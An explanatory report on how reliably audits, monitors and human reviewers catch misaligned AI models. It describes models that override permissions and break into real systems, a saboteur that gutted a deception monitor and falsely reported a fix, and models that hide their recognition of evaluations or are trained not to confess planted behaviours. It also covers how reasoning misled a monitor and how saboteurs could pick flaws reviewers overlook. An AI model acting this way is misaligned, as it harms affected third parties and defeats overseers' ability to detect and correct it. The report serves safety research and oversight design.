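Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained the model to add the sign to its own answers, and to leave both the sign and any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning. The researchers could then use the sign in the final answer to tell when the model believed a prompt was a test.

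On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers. When the prompt stated that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell to 0.1%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, stating that this was an evaluation raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%.

The researchers then tried three kinds of tool for reading activations. They scored each tool by how often it ranked a randomly chosen answer with the sign above a randomly chosen answer without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

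| Tool | How it works | Median score of the best version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Look for a direction in the activations that separates tests from real use | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens | Translates activations into the words they make more likely | 0.72 |
| Activation oracles | A second model answers questions about the activations | 0.63 |

These scores somewhat overstate how well the tools work, because they come from the best of many versions, measured at the point in the text where it scored highest. On one of the four sets of prompts, all three tools did about as well as guessing.

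The setting was easy in one way, since the model mostly reacted to obvious cues such as an exam format. But the sign may be an imperfect label for recognition, which may partly explain why the detection tools failed. The sign seldom appeared when the model worked as an agent with tools, even if the prompt announced an evaluation, and developers most want to know about sabotage in agent tasks. Regardless of why the detection tools failed, a developer cannot yet use them to confirm that a model mistook a test for real use.

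The evidence is also mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues review one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so made little difference to open models' answers.

### What a clean audit is worth

An audit is less dependent on representative tests, because the auditors can search wherever they expect to find something. Its value depends on its detection rate d, the share of misaligned models in which it finds the problem. If the auditors never accuse a sound model, Bayes' rule gives the doubt that remains after a clean result:

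q′ = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Suppose the probability q that a model is misaligned is 5% before an audit, and the audit detects half of all misaligned models. Of 1,000 such models, 50 are misaligned. The audit detects 25 of them, and the other 25 are among the 975 models that pass. The probability that a model that passes is misaligned is therefore 25/975, or about 2.6%. To get this below 1%, the audit would have to detect more than 80% of misaligned models.

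A second clean audit would lower the probability that the model is misaligned to 1.3%, if it missed flaws independently of the first. Repeating the same audit would lower it much less, because it would tend to miss the same flaws again. False alarms also make a clean result slightly less informative. If the auditors wrongly flagged one in ten sound models, the probability of misalignment after one clean result would be 2.8%, and a model they flagged would have only a 21% chance of being misaligned.

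Researchers cannot measure d directly for natural flaws because they do not know how many flaws auditors have missed. They therefore plant flaws in models and see whether auditors find them.

### How often auditors find planted flaws

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. They planted each behaviour using either sample conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it. They also trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

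The auditor was an agent built on a small Claude model, Haiku 4.5. It questioned each version and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right. They repeated each audit 16 times and varied the tools available to the agent. The last column of this table applies Bayes' rule to a starting doubt of 5%.

| What the agent had, besides ordinary chat | Success rate | Doubt left by a clean audit |
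|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% | 3.3% |
| Continuations of raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% | 2.2% |
| The model's guesses at the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% | 2.4% |
| Replies whose opening words the auditor chose, with a helper | 51.6% | 2.5% |
| Records from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing program | 30.9% | 3.5% |
| A change to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% | 3.9% |

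Some tools made the audit worse. The change meant to make models honest often led them to report misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads. With the Petri records, the agent asked about a third as many questions of its own. It found a tendency to give in to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it found a concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

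The agent also did not always make use of good tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask for continuations of raw text but had no helper, it never asked for any. When it used SAEs, which break activations down into recognisable features, the output sometimes contained the relevant clue, but the agent failed to work out what it meant.

The training method mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with versions trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with versions trained on sample conversations and given the stronger training, and no tool raised its success rate on them by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. A developer does not know which group a real model resembles, so the 58% in the table could be far too optimistic.

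Real audits may do better, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and worked without human help. In Anthropic's earlier *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. But the scoring in *AuditBench* is generous, because an auditor of a real model has no answer key and somebody would have to investigate all ten guesses.

Anthropic has also tested a shortened version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic. The researchers made the saboteurs by instructing a model to sabotage internal tasks, removing the instruction from the records, and training on what was left. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitors AI output for deception,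 one saboteur replaced the program's lists of warning signs with empty ones and reported that it had fixed the problem.

The automated agent produced about 2,100 records for each model from roughly 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman then had two hours to judge all five models, the same job he does in Anthropic's real audits. He classified every model correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others.

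| Method | Saboteurs found |
|---|---|
| Automated agent alone | 1 of 3 |
| Automated agent and human auditor | 3 of 3 |

The automated agent had nearly always described the sabotage correctly in its summaries of single records. But it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into an overall report, because even the two harmless models misbehaved in various minor ways. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring records himself. The researchers think the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

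Three successes out of three is weak evidence that the audit is reliable. A method that finds only 37% of such saboteurs would still find three in a row 5% of the time. The two harmless models provide even less evidence about how often the audit would wrongly flag a harmless one.

The saboteurs were also easy to detect. They had not been trained to hide their sabotage, some of them wrote out their plans in their reasoning, and they sabotaged some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect models that do only slightly worse work than they could to be much harder to detect, since each failure would look like an honest mistake. They also point out that a model might behave well whenever it notices an automated auditor.

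### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The developer needs to know d for natural flaws, but the exercises measure it for planted ones, which may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal workings, whereas a flaw that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. A planted flaw also has a short description, written in advance, that an auditor can guess, while a natural flaw may be a tendency that nobody has named.

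In another respect, planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. The models in *AuditBench* were specifically trained not to confess their flaws, whereas a model with a natural flaw may not try to hide it and might describe it if someone asked the right question.

The two kinds of exercise also differ in what the auditor knows at the start. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent was told to find a planted behaviour, so it could assume there was one. The auditor of an ordinary new model has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is a flaw to find. The planted behaviours therefore give a rough idea of which tools help, but any value of d taken from them is a guess when applied to a natural flaw. Four incidents in 2026 show how a developer's audits performed on natural flaws.

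### Four incidents that the audits did not predict

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

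Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, and deleted a user's account. An internal research model broke into another company's systems after its own target had shut down. Anthropic later found a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had entered a stranger's machine. That model had tried to abandon its task, but the command failed.

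Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, before the company knew of the fourth case. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they were using was simulated, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this.

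In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew that judgement. It wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they said they believed. It now saw two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

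The evidence on Mythos 5 came mainly from replaying parts of the record. Analysts showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. But during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

The analysts also changed the evidence just before the model committed to publishing the package. Stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

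Mythos 5's answers to questions were no more dependable. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions, and 27% of the time when the analysts described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Tools that read the model's activations showed weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive. The company found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest.

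A single record of a model's behaviour can mislead. In one record, the research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company, and in July Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models behave better. When the analysts later replayed the record from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had turned up milder cases of both problems, but the company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Once it built such an exercise, with an automated auditor trying to provoke bad behaviour, the problem was easy to reproduce:

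| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |

The rule of three would not have helped here. Mythos 5 misbehaved in most runs under the right conditions, but the tests had left those conditions out, so running more of the same tests would not have caught the failure. A million clean results from other exercises would have put a very low upper bound on p without measuring how often the model misbehaved in this one.

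The new results are hard to interpret too. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had said it believed at least part of its surroundings was fake, and it was right. Developers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test than it would in real use. These models seem to have behaved worse when they thought nothing was real, so the percentages may overstate how often they would cause harm in a situation they believed was real. However, the incidents show that a model can wrongly believe its surroundings are fake and cause harm as a result.

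An earlier comparison may have contained a warning. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

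The assessment also bears on the practice of choosing older models as monitors. Anthropic staged 12 scenarios that tend to provoke biased reasoning and scored the results from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Claude Opus 4.6, the older model that monitors Mythos Preview, was among the worst, with a median of at least 5. Mythos Preview had a median of 1. The models were carrying out tasks in these scenarios, not judging others' work, so Opus 4.6 may be a better monitor than its score suggests, but the result gives no reason to presume that the older model reasons more honestly.

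Anthropic then ran several of its monitors on the records of the incidents. One monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, reviews records after the event and looks mainly for sabotage. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5's reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated and the actions were therefore permitted. When the analysts removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the chain's terms, s was close to zero for these records, although nothing suggests that the monitor had bad aims.

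Other monitors did better. The classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests in released models would have stopped all three main incidents, but they would also block the exercises themselves, so Anthropic does not use them in such tests. New monitors that block escapes from a test environment caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the first incidents became known. Auto mode, whose checker does not see the agent's explanations, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's.

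Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem. The monitor built on Opus 4.8 would have caught the research model's incident, but probably only because the model's reasoning eventually identified the harm. The monitor flagged nothing in that record when the reasoning was removed. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and send a record to reviewers if either run flagged it, but this would also produce more false alarms.

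## How often reviewers miss flaws that are there

When a monitor sends a harmful record to a reviewer, the reviewer recognises the harm with probability h. Developers have no collection of records from real scheming models on which to measure h, so much of the evidence comes from people who checked commands, code or scientific papers in which researchers had planted flaws.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

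A reviewer makes a *hit* by objecting to a harmful item and a *miss* by letting it pass. Objecting to a harmless item is a *false alarm*. The hit rate is the recognition rate, h, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless items the reviewer objects to.

A recognition rate means little without f, because a reviewer can raise h by objecting more often. Without reading anything, a reviewer can reach h = 1 by rejecting every item, or h = 0.5 by tossing a coin for each. In both cases f equals h, so an objection is no evidence that an item is harmful. The ratio h/f measures how strongly an objection indicates harm. If it is 10, the reviewer is ten times as likely to object to a harmful item as to a harmless one.

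The checker in Claude Code's auto mode shows the tradeoff between the two rates. Its fast first stage is instructed to block when in doubt, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first blocked. Anthropic measured both the first stage alone and the full checker on the same real actions.

| Checker | Misses | False alarms | h/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 11 |
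| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% | about 200 |

The first stage would be the better checker if catching harmful actions were all that mattered. But it would interrupt about 850 of 10,000 harmless actions, while the two stages together would interrupt 40. People face a similar trade-off. Developers who report more real vulnerabilities in a security review also tend to report more false ones. How much the false alarms matter depends on how rare harmful items are.

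### Approving actions one at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on people who approve an agent's actions as it works. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

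The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

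If either the checker or the tester could stop a command alone, together they would have stopped 943, hardly more than the checker would have without the tester. But the chain of checks requires both to object, which on these figures would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13%. The true number would presumably be higher, because a tester who knew that the checker had flagged a command would have examined it more carefully.

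The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. But Anthropic's data on ordinary use suggest that habit plays a part. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans.

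Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Testers didn't need a reason to refuse a prompt, so one who refused one prompt in seven at random would have caught the dangerous command about as often. Users refuse 3% of prompts in ordinary work, which suggests that the testers did better than chance. If the testers refused harmless commands at about that rate, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a harmless one.

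The testers were not working in their own code, which probably lowered the human rate, because they had little to lose and may not have known what a normal command looked like there. They also knew that they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, both of which raised the rate. Anthropic was also promoting a product. It published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, without fully describing the methods.

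A comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 suggests the same. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users choose their mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

Neither comparison tested careful review. In its earlier post on auto mode, Anthropic called the checker arguably a regression for someone who approves every action with care, and in the August announcement it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The 13.6% is good evidence that routine approval is a weak check, but we can infer much less from it about researchers who read some 50 records a week that a monitor has flagged as odd.

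### What developers notice in code review

Reading a flagged record is more like reviewing code, where a person studies a piece of work and comments on it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers didn't mention security.

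For 80 of the participants, the code built a database query directly from user input, which lets an attacker insert commands. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. The other 66 got code that accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. In both cases, the underlying mistake is that the program doesn't validate its input.

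The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Planted flaw | Found unprompted | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 reviewers) | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity (66 reviewers) | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |
| Total (146 reviewers) | 66 (45%) | 20 | 60 (41%) |

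The warning helped only a quarter of the people who had missed the flaw, even though it was true in every case, whereas a monitor can raise false alarms. Some people who never found the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug too, to check that participants were making an effort.

The same group then tested whether instructions given at the start would help more. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

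| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Without the instruction, 8 of 33 reviewers (24%) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 84 of 117 (72%) with it. The odds rose about eightfold, from 8:25 to 84:33, while the share of reviewers who found a vulnerability tripled.

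The researchers found no statistically significant benefit from the checklists, even though both had items that pointed to the planted flaws. Some reviewers ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review, and others lacked the knowledge to use it. One had judged during the review that MD5 was a good choice.

The gain from the instruction could have come partly from reviewers objecting to more things in general, and the researchers did not report how often reviewers raised false alarms. But guessing would have helped much less here than with a permission prompt, because a reviewer scored a hit only by writing a comment that identified the flaw.

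Many developers apparently don't think about security until someone raises it. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) asked 182 practitioners which issues they focus on when they review code, and only 9 mentioned security. After the survey brought up security, 111 said they always consider it.

A reviewer who receives an item from a monitor already knows that something looked suspicious, so the rates for instructed reviewers are the better guide to h. This assumes the monitor points the reviewer to the right kind of problem. If its summary describes a mistake in the tests, the reviewer may study the tests and miss a password leak elsewhere in the code.

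The reviewers in both experiments were also fairly willing. Of the 472 people who opened the first study's website, only 146 produced a usable review, and the researchers excluded those who had skipped or skimmed the task. People who review all day, with less time for each item, may do worse.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

Developers want strong models to do research, among other things, and journals have tested how well people find errors in research papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. They sent every reviewer the same three papers during the study. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper.

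The reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a similar trial in which 221 reviewers found on average two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none.

Individual reviewers varied widely around these averages. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for Schroter and colleagues' lowest average, 2.58. If all the reviewers had been equally likely to find any given error, and each find had been independent of the others, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. So some reviewers were probably much better or more careful than others, and the chance of catching a harmful item depends a good deal on who reads it.

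Training made little difference in Schroter and colleagues' trial. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, has since reviewed ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concludes that training may slightly improve how well they detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how complete the published reports are. Similarly, the checklists for code reviewers had no clear effect.

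The share of errors found understates how well peer review works in one respect, because a reviewer who has found three serious errors can reject the paper without looking for the other six. Over 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper reported biased randomisation, the error noticed most often, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. But a model that sabotages research may need only one flaw, and a reviewer who misses it won't have eight other errors to find that could also lead to rejection.

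AI systems can now review papers too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

The best of these scores are far higher than the human ones, although the papers and errors were different. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a system that objected to every sentence would have found most of the inserted mistakes. The combined score is especially hard to judge because each extra system adds false alarms as well as hits.

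### When experts disagree about the right answer

In these experiments the researchers knew where the flaws were. Much of safety research has no known answers to check reviewers against, because it concerns how future systems will behave or methods that nobody has tried yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experienced safety researchers agree about which research proposals are good.

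Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people assigned to each question. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preference between two proposals against the preferences of the two people in the other pair.

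| Judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |

Random guessing would give 50%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, and the 68% applies to only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time. A more common method, which counts only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

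Recordings of the discussions show that 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time or better preparation could prevent many of these. More careful reading would do little about the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views on how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success.

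Choosing between two proposals is a different task from recognising sabotage. All the proposals came from a model trying to write good ones, so many of the pairs may have been close in quality, and a deliberately useless proposal might be easier to spot. But a model could also slow safety research deliberately by recommending the less useful of two plausible projects, and a reviewer who disagreed would have little reason to suspect more than a difference of opinion. For this kind of work h has no clear value, because nobody can say with confidence which objections are hits.

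### Why deliberate concealment is probably harder to spot

A saboteur can choose the kind of flaw that reviewers miss most often, whereas honest mistakes include kinds that reviewers know well. Suppose half of all honest mistakes are like the SQL injection that Braz and colleagues planted in 2021, and half are like the unchecked quantity. Reviewers who had no warning would catch (65% + 21%) / 2 = 43% of them. A sabotaging model would use only unchecked quantities, and h would fall to 21%. With more kinds of flaw to choose from, the lowest rate can only stay the same or fall. The model would have to know which flaws people overlook, but a strong model could plausibly learn that from published code reviews or from these experiments.

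Researchers who plant flaws also make sure that someone can find them. In both experiments by Braz and colleagues, the code on the screen was enough to reveal the vulnerability, and two security engineers had found both flaws in the second experiment before the study began. But a saboteur might spread a flaw over several files, each of which looks harmless when read alone.

Omissions seem to be especially hard to notice. In Litvak's experiment, all seven of the errors that no AI system found were ones where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Seven errors are too few to establish a rule, and human reviewers may miss different kinds of errors. But leaving something out is an easy way to conceal a problem. One of the models that Treutlein and colleagues trained to sabotage work did something similar when it emptied a monitoring program's lists of warning signs.

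A saboteur can also give the reviewer a reason to move on. One participant in the 2022 experiment overlooked the outdated password protection because they expected another part of the software could change the setting. The participant thought of this reason unaided, but a model could supply it in a comment next to the flaw.

Reviewers who notice a sabotaged line may still take it for an ordinary bug. In experiments that test reviewers on honest mistakes, catching the flaw counts as a success, and fixing the line does remove the flaw. But if nobody suspects intent, the developer doesn't learn that the model sabotaged the code, and the model can try again in the next task.

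Clumsy sabotage could, however, be easier to catch than an honest mistake. Sabotage has to achieve something, and that can leave traces that a random mistake would not, such as an outside address to which the code sends data. Reviewers who expect sabotage may also read with more suspicion than the *BMJ*'s reviewers did. But if a capable model takes care to hide a flaw, the same reviewers with the same instructions will probably recognise it less often than they recognise honest mistakes. None of these experiments shows how much less often.

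## Why reviewers miss more when harmful cases are rare

In the experiments on code review and scientific papers, every item contained at least one planted flaw, but a developer's reviewers should see harmful items far less often. *Prevalence* is the share of reviewed items that are harmful. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when prevalence is low, which they call the low-prevalence effect. Nearly all the evidence comes from people looking for things in pictures, so it applies to reviewers of code and transcripts only by analogy.

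### The search experiments

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures of objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In 2007 the same group used X-ray images of luggage, which are harder to search, and people missed 46% of the targets when targets were rare.

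Training does not remove the effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that it occurs in trained radiologists and in newly trained US airport screeners, whom Wolfe and others studied in 2013.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) reports the most realistic test, which took place in a hospital. Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a breast screening service. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half of them showed cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. The two settings differed in other ways too, but the researchers point out that readers should have been more motivated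 in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

*The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) used records from a phone game in which players search X-ray images of bags for 78 forbidden items. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. Reviewers would also lack practice at recognising sabotage, since most of them have never seen a real case.

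### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

Psychologists explain the effect with two thresholds. The first, the quitting threshold, determines how long a person searches before deciding that there is no target. After many pictures without a target, people give up sooner. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that people also look at fewer objects in each picture.

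The second is the amount of evidence a person needs before calling something a target. People who expect few targets demand more evidence, so they can look straight at one and dismiss it.

A simple model shows how strong the pull on this second threshold can be. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each item is. Harmless items average 0 on this scale and harmful ones average 2, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer objects to everything above some threshold. If p is the prevalence, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes overall is

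threshold = 1 + ½ × ln((1 − p)/p)

| Prevalence | Best threshold | Harmful items missed | False alarms among harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling harmful from harmless items in all three rows. At a prevalence of 1%, a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will let nine out of ten harmful items through. To keep the threshold at 1.0, the reviewer would have to consider one miss as bad as 99 false alarms. People in experiments shift their thresholds in the same direction, but not nearly as far.

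*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they would say one was present. Their threshold shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, which is a very large effect. Rarity did not reliably change how well they could tell targets from other objects, and professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The average is probably too high, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

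Speed alone cannot explain the pattern. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, as expected with a lower evidence threshold, but they did not give their very frequent "present" answers any faster. How much the evidence and quitting thresholds each contribute also depends on the task. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the misses to the evidence threshold alone.

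Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got feedback after every picture on whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that a picture had no target, which strengthens the expectation that the next one won't have one either. In some realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with feedback.

### The dispute over hasty answers

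Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many of these misses are slips. A person who has pressed the "absent" key hundreds of times may press it again just as they notice the target. To test this, they had 20 people search for tools and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer.

| Prevalence | Missed without a correction key | Missed with a correction key |
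|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People used the key almost entirely to correct misses, so they had evidently seen many of the targets. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect when people can correct themselves. That conclusion is too strong, because the miss rate with the key still rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer, and an experiment with ten people per group could easily fail to confirm a real increase.

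Later experiments used realistic luggage images, where guns and knives are hard to spot. People still missed more targets when targets were rare, even when they could press a key to correct a mistake or were forced to slow down. Slips therefore explain much of the effect in quick, easy searches, but in harder searches people mostly either fail to find the target or see it and dismiss it.

AI oversight includes both kinds of task. Approving permission prompts resembles the easy search. Claude Code users approve nearly all of these prompts, and could well click "approve" before they notice that a command is dangerous. An undo button or a short delay before the command runs might catch some of those errors. Neither would do much to help a researcher who spends ten minutes on a flagged record and wrongly decides that it is harmless.

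### When a machine has already given its opinion

Reviewers usually know how the monitor rated an item. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as users' tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The risk of this bias is greatest when a developer asks reviewers to sample items the monitor has cleared, to find out what it misses. The reviewers expect few of these items to be harmful, and they know that the monitor has already cleared each one.

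The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops overstate the harm compared with using no AI, because correct suggestions presumably raised accuracy above what the readers would have achieved alone.

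People can also defer to a machine after reaching the right judgement themselves. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes an experiment in which doctors in training received wrong risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases that the doctors had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. A code reviewer might likewise notice a flaw and approve the change anyway, so h would have to include what reviewers do about flaws as well as whether they notice them.

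The effort of objecting also affects how much reviewers miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Objecting to a strong model's output also takes extra work, because it usually starts an investigation, while approving it takes one click.

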